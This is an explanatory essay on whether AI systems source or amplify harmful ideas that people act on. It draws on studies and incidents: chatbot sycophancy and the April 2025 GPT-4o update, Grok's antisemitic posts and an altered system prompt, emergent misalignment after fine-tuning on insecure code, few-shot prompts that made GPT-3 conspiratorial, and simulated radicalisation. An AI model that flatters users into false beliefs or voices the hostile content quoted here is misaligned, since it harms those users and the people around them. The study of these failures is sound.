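# Can AI systems originate and spread harmful ideas that people then act on?

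## What does it mean for AI to spread a harmful idea that people act on?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can harm people in two broad ways. A system can cause the harm directly, as when a program breaks into a hospital's computer network or a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Or a system can produce or pass on an idea, and a person who acts on it causes the harm. For example, a chatbot's answer might convince someone to stop taking a medicine. A platform might recommend a video to thousands of viewers, one of whom comes to believe that a minority group is plotting against him and attacks one of its members. A harmful idea, in this sense, is a belief, ideology or piece of advice that, if someone acts on it, leads to serious harm to that person or to others.

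A program needs much less capability to cause harm through ideas than to break into a network. Breaking in requires it to plan, use tools and recover from its errors with little human help. It only has to produce text to give someone a bad idea, because the person is the one who acts on it.

AI can spread a harmful idea that people act on without anyone intending it. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) list inciting crime and radicalisation among the deliberate misuses of AI, but they treat unplanned harms separately, such as those from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) relays a broader worry that widely used AI systems might change what people believe as a side effect, because nobody instructed the systems not to.

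*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* places these models in a line with writing, print, film and internet search, and says that eighteenth-century advances in printing played an important role in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. The comparison shows that a technology can help spread ideas that people act on even if, like a printing press, it has no aims. It is weaker on authorship, because a person wrote each pamphlet, while a chatbot can display a sentence that no person wrote or meant.

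### How the systems work

Today's chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that developers train on vast amounts of text from books, websites and forums. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. After a huge number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including a conspiracy theorist's, because developers filter the training text but cannot catch everything. A model in this state makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. People compare or rate its answers, and the training makes answers like the ones they approved more likely. For mathematics and programming, developers can also reward answers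 that pass a computer's check. A computer can't check advice about a family quarrel in this way, so developers use human approval as a substitute for quality. People sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them, which is one cause of sycophancy.

A recommendation algorithm is software that chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees, usually without writing any of it. When someone opens a social media app, a typical system picks out hundreds of candidate posts and estimates how likely the user is to click on each one, watch it to the end, reply or share. It combines those estimates into a score using weights set by the company, and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. Whatever the user does next becomes data for later estimates. The score does not account for truth unless the company adds a term for it, and a post that makes people furious can do well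 because furious people reply. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) counts recommendation algorithms among the systems that now form a dominant "epistemic infrastructure", meaning the machinery through which a society comes to know things. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) emphasizes that these algorithms help determine which ideas spread and which fade into obscurity. Both claims are about what sorts ideas, not about how much the sorting changes people's minds.

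### From an idea to an act

For an idea to lead to harm, someone or something has to produce it, it has to spread, and a person has to accept it and then act on it. The process can stop at any of these steps. A chatbot can write terrible advice that its user ignores, and a rumour can reach a million people who don't believe it. Many people hold violent beliefs for years and never hurt anyone.

The number of harmful acts is the number of people an idea reaches, multiplied by the share who accept it and the share of those who then act on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an idea reaches a million people, one in a hundred accepts it, and one in ten thousand of those who accept it acts. That gives one harmful act, or two if the idea were twice as convincing. But if nobody knows whether the last figure is one in ten thousand or one in ten million, then measuring precisely how convincing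 the idea is does almost nothing to help predict the number of acts. Even a tiny rate of action can matter if the audience is large enough. The rates may also depend on each other, because the people most easily convinced may be unusually likely or unlikely to act.

In practice, too, one of these steps can occur without the next. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read a set of one-sided information cards. The rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model with hidden instructions to argue for one side. In half of these chats, the researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative tactics,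 such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other half, they instructed it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Afterwards the researchers asked participants for their views again and gave them a chance to act on those views. In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition or donate part of a small bonus.

In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its responses when it was instructed to, and in 8.8% when it was not. Both versions changed more minds and won more signatures than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions on either measure. The amount of manipulation in the text was a poor predictor of its success. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, though this is a correlation from an exploratory analysis.

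Belief and action did not always change together either. Talking to the model about policy produced more signatures than the cards did, but no detectable rise in donations. On health, the version with manipulative instructions reversed more people's preference between two supplements, but participants were no more likely to pay for a trial or ask to see an adviser. Indian participants were more willing than the others to commit to an action on health and policy, although their existing beliefs had strengthened less. These were small acts with a few dollars at stake, because no ethics board would let researchers induce real harm. Akbulut and colleagues therefore give good evidence that the links are separate, but very little evidence about how often a conversation leads to serious harm.

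An AI system *sources* an idea when it produces one that the person did not supply and would probably not have come across otherwise. It *amplifies* an existing idea when it spreads the idea to more people or makes one person hold it more firmly. *Uptake* is a person's acceptance of an idea as true or as a reason to act, and does not include the act itself.

The remaining distinction is between *motive*, the reason someone would do harm, and *means*, the know-how for doing it. A chatbot supplies means when it gives technical help to someone who already wants to hurt a rival. It supplies a motive when it convinces someone that his family is poisoning him, and he may need no technical help to act on that belief. Fears about AI and biological weapons are mostly about means. A safeguard that withholds dangerous know-how does not, by itself, prevent an AI system from giving someone a motive.

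### Three invented cases

A man loses a promotion and tells a chatbot that his manager has it in for him. The chatbot agrees. Over several weeks he reports new slights, the chatbot treats each one as significant, and he becomes certain that he is right. He brought the idea himself, so the chatbot amplified it, only to him, but did not source it. If he then assaults the manager, the chatbot contributed to his motive but did not give him the means. If the chatbot had also suggested that his colleagues were involved, and he probably would not have reached that idea alone, the chatbot would have sourced it. A single conversation can include both amplification and sourcing, sometimes within one paragraph, and it is hard to tell them apart by studying only the final belief.

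For example, a resident posts a false rumour on social media that a local shopkeeper has abducted a child. The post draws angry replies, the recommendation algorithm scores it highly, and by evening its audience has grown from a few hundred to two hundred thousand. Most readers scroll past, but a dozen go to the shop and smash it up. The algorithm amplified the rumour by showing it to more people, but did not write any of it. It is harder to establish what would have happened without the algorithm. In a small town, the rumour might have reached the same dozen people by telephone, in which case the algorithm added many readers but no damage. Who deserves the blame is a separate question, and the answer need not follow the causal one.

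In the remaining case, a woman asks a chatbot for low-salt recipes. The chatbot provides them and adds that with a diet like this she can stop taking her blood pressure tablets. She had not asked about the tablets or considered stopping them. If she would probably not have met the advice elsewhere, the chatbot sourced it, even if the same bad advice is on a web page she would never have opened. She might accept it within ten seconds, since it is welcome and comes with useful recipes. Her motive is hard to describe, because she has no wish to harm anyone and the chatbot gave her a reason to do something she wrongly believed was safe. Safeguards that look for malice or distress in the user's messages would miss this case.

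Of the three, the promotion story could most easily turn into radicalisation, the process by which a person adopts extremist beliefs and, in some cases, comes to support or use violence. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism, adds that the person's identity becomes increasingly tied to the beliefs. It also includes conspiracy theories among those beliefs, so its definition covers more than political or religious extremism. Under either definition, a person can radicalise without ever becoming violent, so proof that a chatbot radicalises its users would not prove that it causes attacks.

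Dukić and colleagues examined about 1,800 responses that ten chatbots gave to prompts on extremist themes. Their study is an audit, a test that feeds a system prepared inputs and scores its outputs without measuring any effect on real users. It therefore provides evidence about the ideas chatbots produce. The researchers note that little data connects exposure to such ideas with what people go on to do, although they cite several documented incidents.

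### Producer, mediator and receiver

Sourcing and amplifying describe what happens to an idea. In *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas*, He, Qiu and colleagues (2025) instead describe the AI system's roles as a producer, mediator and receiver of information. Theirs is a position paper and reports no measurements. They argue that the way developers build AI systems contains mechanisms of hidden influence, that social dynamics can magnify this influence until it becomes dangerous, and that early intervention might still reverse the outcome.

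A mediator stands between people, like the feed that carried the rumour or, less visibly, a tool that polishes a post before its author publishes it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, report that language models consistently changed the direction of posts on contested topics, even when explicitly told to preserve the meaning. They then simulated social networks to show how such small changes could add up and shift public opinion, though so far they have shown this shift only in simulation.

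AI systems take in what people write, both when they respond to a user's message and when developers train new models on text by people whom older models influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examines this feedback loop. In its mathematical model, the feedback and people's excessive trust in the AI can together leave a whole population confident in a false belief. The evidence from real use is weaker. In WildChat, a collection of logged chatbot conversations, the variety of concepts fell around the release of new model versions, which the paper counts as partial support. But a loss of variety doesn't show that people came to share a false belief, let alone a harmful one.

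The producer's position is the easiest to misread, because a system can produce new text without originating the idea in it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes generative AI, which writes text or makes images, as having begun to operate as an independent source of innovation. The chatbot that took the employee's side replied to his suspicion with thousands of words of new text, but for most of those weeks the idea in them was still his.

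## Can an AI system originate a harmful idea?

Many people would say no, because they think a language model only recombines its training text. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, takes roughly this view in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), where he says language models are "still just doing the statistical trick of predicting the next word". On this view, a model produces a hateful sentence because people once wrote hateful sentences and a developer trained the model on them.

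Hall is right about the mechanism, but people also build ideologies out of older ones, and if borrowing rules out originating, hardly any human ideologist has originated anything. The gunman who attacked shoppers in El Paso, Texas, in 2019 opened his manifesto by endorsing the man who had attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, a few months earlier. He added that Hispanic people had not been his target until he read the Christchurch gunman's manifesto, *The Great Replacement*, which took its title from a French writer. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) reprints the paragraph from his manifesto.

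Whether a writer meant an idea makes little difference to a reader who sees it on a screen and believes it. A more careful objector could reply that the gunman, unlike a model, meant what he wrote, and that difference may well matter for blame.

Three tests help to sort the cases:

- **Novelty:** had anybody put the idea forward before?
- **Request:** did the user ask for the idea, or bring it into the conversation?
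- **Exposure:** would this person probably have met the idea anyway?

An AI system is the source of an idea if the person neither asked for it nor had already encountered it, even if the idea is centuries old. Novelty is a stricter test, and it comes in degrees, since a new sentence is much easier to produce than a new doctrine. Novelty also has some practical importance, because moderators and teachers can more easily prepare for slogans they already know.

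### Extremist text to order

McGuffie and Newhouse, who study terrorism at the Middlebury Institute in California, ran one of the earliest tests. They asked GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, about QAnon, a conspiracy theory in which Donald Trump is fighting a secret cabal of satanic elites. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 gave neutral answers, such as that there was no evidence that the anonymous "Q" was a military intelligence official. When the researchers put three conspiratorial questions and answers before the same questions, GPT-3's answers became consistently conspiratorial and described Q as an insider. Asked about vaccines, which the examples had not mentioned, it answered that they were a means of sterilising people.

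The researchers also gave GPT-3 a thread from Iron March, a defunct neo-Nazi forum. It wrote new threads on topics they had not supplied, but all of them stayed within ideologies that the forum's members had promoted. The same team had needed 10 to 12 hours of extra training on real manifestos to get comparable text from the previous model, GPT-2, so GPT-3 mainly reduced the effort required.

The ideas GPT-3 produced here were not new, and McGuffie and Newhouse had largely asked for them. The vaccine answer is a partial exception because they raised the subject but not the claim. Someone who mentions one part of a conspiracy theory to a model may therefore get the rest of it back. McGuffie and Newhouse did not show any of this text to readers, so they could not tell whether it would have convinced anyone.

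Developers have since trained their chatbots to resist such prompts, but other people can undo that training. *'RedPilled AI'* (Siegel, 2023) reports that after Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, users of the forum 4chan took only about two weeks to find ways to modify it substantially, and posted screenshots of altered versions producing antisemitic conspiracy theories. The far-right platform Gab later built its own chatbot, Arya. People who make such chatbots, or who use a model to generate propaganda, already hold the ideas they want it to express. The model gives them more text and perhaps more readers.

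### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to users of the social network X who tag it. In early July 2025, xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any user's message, to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that a few days later a troll account named Cindy Steinberg called children who had died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok's replies drew attention to the surname with an antisemitic catchphrase. A user asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok named Adolf Hitler. When another user asked why, Grok described rounding people up and sending them to camps, and called this effective.

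xAI apologised within the week. It blamed an update that, in the words quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts". The faulty version ran for 16 hours, and the company said that the underlying model was not at fault, as JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic violent content* reports. A longer statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, describes experiments to find the guilty instructions. xAI singled out three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, the company said, they made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown, including hate speech in the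 same thread.

If that explanation is correct, Grok mostly amplified its users' ideas. It fits the Hitler answer well, because the user's question already assumed that there was a problem to deal with. It fits the remark about the surname less well, because in NPR's account Grok made the remark before users asked what it meant. xAI also had an obvious interest in attributing the ideas to its users and the fault to a few lines of instructions. Grok did not invent the catchphrase, which was an old meme.

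An earlier episode is clearer on the request test. In May 2025 Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that the state is organising the killing of white farmers. When one user asked only whether a pitcher's reported pay was accurate, Grok called the genocide claim "highly debated", but added that South African courts had rejected it. Someone at xAI, not the users, had prompted these remarks. The company blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. A chatbot can therefore raise an idea its user did not ask for because someone else has instructed it to, without the user knowing.

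The baseball fan might have come across the "white genocide" story even without Grok. Musk and Trump were both promoting it at the time, as Czopek notes, and antisemitic posts had surged on X after Musk bought the platform. Regular users had a fair chance of encountering either idea from another person.

### Hostile answers to harmless questions

Someone's instructions had pointed Grok towards offensive material, but Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues found a case in which a model produced such material without instructions of that kind. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes their experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model then behind most versions of ChatGPT, which means that they trained it a little further on a small, specialised dataset. This consisted of 6,000 programming requests, each with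 an answer containing a security flaw. The dataset did not label the flaws and contained no politics.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. When they asked the resulting model for three philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AIs are superior to humans and should enslave them. It also praised Nazis and suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband poison him. Such answers made up 20% of responses to a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never gave them. The researchers named this effect *emergent misalignment*. Fine-tuning on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, also produced it. In experiments at Imperial College London, fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice produced it far more often than fine-tuning on insecure code did.

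Of all the cases here, this is the clearest one in which nobody requested the harmful ideas. The users' questions were harmless, and the developers had asked only for bad code. The remark about the husband introduced a grievance, but not the idea of murder. Exposure is harder to judge, because these were laboratory models with no public users. The ideas were hardly new, since science fiction has depicted machines enslaving humanity for about a century.

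In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of these ideas inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, or features. Researchers can label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The OpenAI team compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and picked out one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model malicious, and weakening it in the fine-tuned versions removed much of the malice.

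Wang and colleagues also produced the effect by reinforcement learning, in which the model sees no examples of bad answers and only receives a higher score when it gives one. A score carries very little information, and they suggest that it could change the model so broadly because it drew on something already in the model. About 200 good examples were enough to restore the model trained on insecure code.

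Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the same suggestion on a different model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf had the model process identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, so any difference in internal activity had to come from the description. Blocking this pattern of difference during fine-tuning on bad advice reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Adding the pattern to a model that had not been trained on bad advice raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. Nadaf does not establish how the pattern got into the model.

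In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origins of emergent misalignment. They identified features that cause misalignment in four smaller models, then searched a million web pages for the ones that activated those features most. These pages contained fictional villains, stories of domination and coercion, first-person accounts of abuse, and a lot of sarcastic opinion writing. Many were blog posts or character descriptions on fan sites.

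This largely supports the recombination objection, since the hostile character probably came from human stories. But when Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the human-written pages, tidied into questions and answers, the models did not become coherently hostile. The best result was 4.58% misaligned answers, from a model that was incoherent about a third of the time. They then had another AI model write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Training on those gave up to 10.42% misaligned answers with far less incoherence, against 3.96% for the same model when the inspiration came from random pages. The dark content mattered, but so did either the question-and-answer format or something about machine-written prose, and the experiment can't separate those two. One possible reading in the paper is that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the role of assistant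 rather than adding a new one.

There are several reasons to treat these findings with caution. The companies do not publish their training data, so Vetter and colleagues searched a substitute collection, and a page that activates a feature did not necessarily help create it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations rest on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals, and questions whether the spread from narrow to broad misbehaviour is surprising from the original model's point of view. One of the founding results is also less certain than it first seemed. Betley and colleagues found that the broad hostility largely disappeared when they presented the insecure code as material for a security course, which suggested that the hostility depended on the apparent intent behind the code. But in Nadaf's fine-tunes, the "educational" versions gave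 misaligned answers at least as often as the ordinary insecure-code versions, at rates of 4.5 to 8.0% compared with 1.8 to 5.2%.

Still, researchers have found the basic effect in several model families. A developer can train a model on mundane material and get one that occasionally recommends a crime to someone who asked about something else.

### Spirals, lobsters and simulated converts

All the ideas so far have recognisable human sources. The best candidate for something newer is a set of beliefs that spread among chatbot users in 2025. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Lopez (2025) went through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found people posting on behalf of chatbot characters that claimed to be sentient. The characters shared oddly specific interests, above all spirals, so Lopez called them "spiral personas". *Parasitic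 AI*, CivAI's shorter version of the investigation, describes their outlook as a quasi-religious ideology about "The Spiral" and recursion. Lopez argues that the personas get users to do things that promote certain interests, including "awakening" more personas. They spread partly through what *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, calls "seeds" and "spores", which carry a persona between users and models.

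Spirals, awakenings and sentient machines are all familiar from New Age writing and science fiction. The particular blend is less familiar, so it would be striking if strangers' chatbots had arrived at it separately. But people who read each other's posts and paste each other's prompts would also end up with matching chatbots. The request test has the same problem. Reddit shows what users chose to publish but usually not how the conversation began, so readers usually can't tell whether a user got the idea from a chatbot that brought up the Spiral unprompted or from another person whose prompt they copied from Reddit.

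It is also unclear whether the idea is harmful. Lopez writes that psychosis was the exception and that many cases seemed fairly benign, although most looked parasitic. A reader replying to the post questioned the parasitic description, arguing that people who believe a chatbot is sentient may think they are giving humanitarian aid, which would make them misguided altruists. Because Lopez looked for accounts that fitted the pattern, the search does not show how common it is among users in general.

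The historian Yuval Noah Harari had anticipated something like this in a 2023 essay for *The Economist*. He wrote that religions have often claimed a non-human source for their holy books, and that AI might soon make the claim true. QAnon's followers had treated cryptic anonymous messages almost as scripture. People had written those messages, as far as anyone knew, but future cults might revere texts written by a machine. The machine wouldn't need to believe anything, or even be original, for this to happen. But Harari assumes that the text is what creates a cult, and most would-be scripture attracts no followers. QAnon also had thousands of people decoding the messages and recruiting their friends. The spiral personas come closest to what Harari described, since some of their users did treat the output as revelation and passed it on.

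An even more literal possible example came in January 2026 from Moltbook, a forum where AI agents (programs that can act online with little supervision) post and comment while people are supposed only to watch. Within days the agents had a religion, Crustafarianism, with scripture and jokes about lobsters shedding their shells. It was harmless and appeared to have no human founder, but a person sets up each agent and can tell it what to post. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to try to distinguish those that people had prompted from those that agents made on their own, because agents left alone check the site at regular intervals and human prompting disrupts that pattern. Li could not trace any of the forum's most famous episodes to an agent that was clearly acting alone. Irregular timing is only indirect evidence of human prompting, but it leaves uncertain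 whether Crustafarianism passes the request test.

Simulations avoid this problem because the researchers know exactly what they asked for. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had one chatbot, the influencer, try to make another, the target, more extreme. The target played one of 3,309 characters, each based on a respondent to the 2024 General Social Survey, a large American opinion survey. The influencer first identified a belief the character cared about, such as the value of time outdoors. The target also picked the belief that mattered least to it from a list of ten trivial ones, such as "Mountains are more inspiring than beaches". In separate 30-turn conversations, the influencer then either reinforced the important belief or promoted the trivial one. In matched control conversations, it discussed the same belief neutrally. Every five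 turns, the researchers asked the target how much the belief mattered to it, how it felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would join a violent protest or go to war.

To compare the two approaches, the researchers took the effect of reinforcement over its control and subtracted the effect of promoting the trivial belief over its own control:

Δ = (reinforced − its control) − (introduced − its control)

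A positive Δ means reinforcement worked better, and Δ was positive on all six measures. Both approaches made the target more extreme than neutral conversation did. Reinforcement also affected related beliefs but barely changed unrelated ones.

In the main experiment, the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, played both sides of every conversation, and no humans took part. A partial repeat with another small model, Qwen3-8B, gave similar results. Seckin and colleagues state that AI agents are not models of humans. There is reason to agree, since the targets became more willing to go to war over matters like the superiority of mountains to beaches. The comparison is also uneven because a preference about scenery is a poor substitute for a new ideology, so the experiment can't show that a chatbot would struggle to introduce a serious one. The influencer invented neither belief. One came from the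 target and the other from the researchers' list, so the study tests how well an idea takes hold once someone has supplied it.

### Would a self-destructive idea die out?

In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better herds and drive out the British. Cattle disease was already spreading, and many people believed her. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved. The Xhosa survived and now number in the millions, but the prophecy lost its following.

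Theorists of cultural evolution would expect that an AI system can originate a harmful idea. In their view, ideas compete for believers much as organisms compete for resources, and an idea that ruins its believers loses the people who would have passed it on. Similarly, a germ that kills too quickly has little time to infect anyone else. This limit weakens when a germ lives mainly in one species and only occasionally infects another, because deaths in the second species hardly affect its spread. By analogy, if AI systems repeated ideas to each other and trained on each other's output, an idea could persist among them however much it harmed the people who picked it up.

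Writing loosened this limit long before computers did. The Christchurch gunman's manifesto still reached the El Paso gunman after its author was imprisoned. A library can keep a deadly idea available for centuries after its last believer has died. Unlike a book, an AI system could also rework the idea for each new reader and raise it with people who hadn't asked about it.

Removing a limit on harmful ideas does not create pressure towards them, though. Ideas that circulated mainly among machines would be those that machines tend to repeat, and most of them might mean nothing to people. People would still have to accept an idea before it could hurt them, and they can often see what happened to those who accepted it earlier. This protects them better against a prophecy that brings famine within a year than against a belief that does its damage over decades. It does not protect someone who is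 alone with a chatbot and sees no other believers.

An idea that still needs people to spread it will spread more if they stay alive and spend their time and money on it than if it kills them. Lopez saw something closer to the first case on Reddit, where people spent their days posting on behalf of their chatbots.

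## How does talking to a chatbot strengthen an extreme belief?

A chatbot can strengthen a belief that it did not originate. For example, a man who lost a promotion tells a chatbot he suspects that his manager is working against him. The chatbot's developers trained it partly on people's approval, and people often approve of agreement, so it replies that what he describes does sound deliberate. The man reads this as the verdict of a well-informed outsider. Now a little surer, he asks which colleagues are helping the manager. The chatbot generates each answer from the whole conversation so far, which now includes its own agreement. If it has a memory feature, a note about the hostile manager may also resurface in a new conversation weeks later.

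Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, call this process bidirectional belief amplification. *Folie à deux* is psychiatrists' term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. They suggest only that a chatbot can play the part of a believer, not that it believes anything. Two of them work in British mental health clinics and report seeing similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania.

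People give extra weight to information that fits what they already think, and they tend to reason towards conclusions that comfort them. Dohnány and colleagues point out that the people who rate a chatbot's answers during training have the same biases, so these biases enter the loop through the chatbot's training as well as through the user.

To test whether a user and a chatbot could reinforce each other's paranoia, researchers had one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play an employee and another play the chatbot. Each conversation lasted ten turns and began with the employee wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a team lunch. The researchers varied how paranoid the employee was and gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Across 300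 conversations, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply. The coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to employee and 0.450 from employee to chatbot, where zero would have meant no influence.

No humans took part in the simulation, and some of the personas had instructions to feed the paranoia. It therefore shows that the loop is possible with this model, but gives very little evidence of how often it happens to people.

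### How training produces agreement

The best-documented case of a chatbot becoming too sycophantic is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing to ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each response on matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The company chooses how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the man with the hostile manager may well press thumbs-up when the chatbot takes his side, and a thumbs-up doesn't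 show whether an answer helped the user or only pleased them.

A small change in the weight that training gives to approval can be enough to make a model favour agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply's score is its quality plus the weight times its approval rating. A reply that questions the man's theory has a quality of 0.7 and an approval rating of 0.5, while one that agrees with him has a quality of 0.4 and an approval rating of 0.9. If the weight is 0.5, the questioning reply scores higher, 0.95 to 0.85. If the weight is 1, the agreeing reply scores higher, 1.3 to 1.2, and training pushes the model towards agreement even though nobody decided that it should flatter people.

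OpenAI thinks something similar happened. Its early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem for much the same reason that the training caused it. The model did well in automated tests, but none of the tests that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it, as one would expect when a model flatters its users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, and later called that the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious, so the company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next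 day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time.

Restoring the old version removed an extreme case of sycophancy but left ChatGPT's ordinary tendency to agree with users. Dukić and colleagues cite an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT was ten times more likely to affirm what a user proposed than to criticise it. That ratio overstates the problem, because much of what people tell a chatbot is true or harmless and deserves agreement. Agreement is sycophantic only if the chatbot would give it whether or not the user was right.

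### How much should agreement count?

Whether the agreement depends on the facts also determines how much the man should learn from it. Say he starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that his manager is working against him. In odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, that is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, then gives:

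new odds = old odds × (chance of this reply if he is right ÷ chance of this reply if he is wrong)

If he assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him when he is right as when he is wrong, each agreeing reply doubles the odds he gives to being right. Five such replies raise those odds from 0.25 to 8, so in one evening his confidence goes from 20% to 89%.

But if the chatbot would have agreed no matter what the manager was doing, the two chances in the formula are equal and the replies carry no information. The user should still be at 20% after five replies or five hundred.

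Real chatbots fall somewhere in between. For example, one might agree automatically 60% of the time and give an honest judgement the other 40%. If its honest judgements favour him two-thirds of the time when he is right and one-third of the time when he is wrong, it agrees 87% of the time when he is right and 73% when he is wrong. Each agreeing reply should then multiply his odds by only about 1.18, and five of them should raise his confidence to 37%.

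Even that overstates the evidence, because multiplying the odds five times assumes five separate pieces of evidence. The chatbot knows only what the man has told it about the manager, and its later replies follow on from its earlier ones, so he has something closer to a single opinion repeated five times. A completely honest chatbot would have the same problem, because it could check whether his story is consistent but not whether it is true.

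In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning well and knowing about sycophancy protect a user from delusional spiraling. They used a mathematical model of a user who applies Bayes' rule without error. She is deciding between two views, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50%. In each round she states one of the views, with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot then looks at two relevant facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and tells her about one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one gives whichever answer best supports the view she just stated, even if it has to make that answer up.

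The user assumes every reply is impartial, so each one multiplies or divides her odds on the false view by 1.5. She becomes 99% sure of it once the replies supporting it outnumber the others by twelve. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often she became that sure within 100 rounds. With an impartial chatbot, she almost never did. She did significantly more often when the chatbot was sycophantic in one round in ten, and in half of the conversations when it was sycophantic in every round. For comparison, Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models gave sycophantic answers 50 to 70% of the time. A chatbot that invented facts at random misled fewer users, because its errors did not depend on what the user had said.

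Two remedies helped only partly. The first stopped the chatbot from inventing anything, but it could still choose which true fact to mention. With two facts to choose from, it could find one that supported the false view in 64% of rounds, compared with 40% if it picked at random. The second remedy was to make the simulated user aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so that she estimated how sycophantic it was as she went along. She was misled far less often, and she noticed the sycophancy when the chatbot agreed in most rounds. At moderate levels of sycophancy, though, she still ended up certain of the false view more often than with an impartial chatbot. Combining the two remedies did not remove the risk. Selected truths misled the wary user more than inventions did, probably because selection is harder to detect.

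The main weakness of this model is that the user learns about the world only from the chatbot. All of the rates are also lower when the user starts out more confident in the truth. So the result is most relevant to someone who starts out undecided and consults nobody else. Knowing about sycophancy did not protect at least two people in widely reported cases, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept believing what the chatbots told them.

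### A conversation with no one else in it

Some real users come close to this isolation. Dukić and colleagues use the term "closed loop" for a sustained private exchange that nobody interrupts to correct a grievance. On a public forum, someone may reply that a post is nonsense. A friend who hears about the manager might know her, remember the deadlines the man missed, or get tired of the subject. A chatbot has none of this outside knowledge, and it is available at any hour for as long as he wants to talk.

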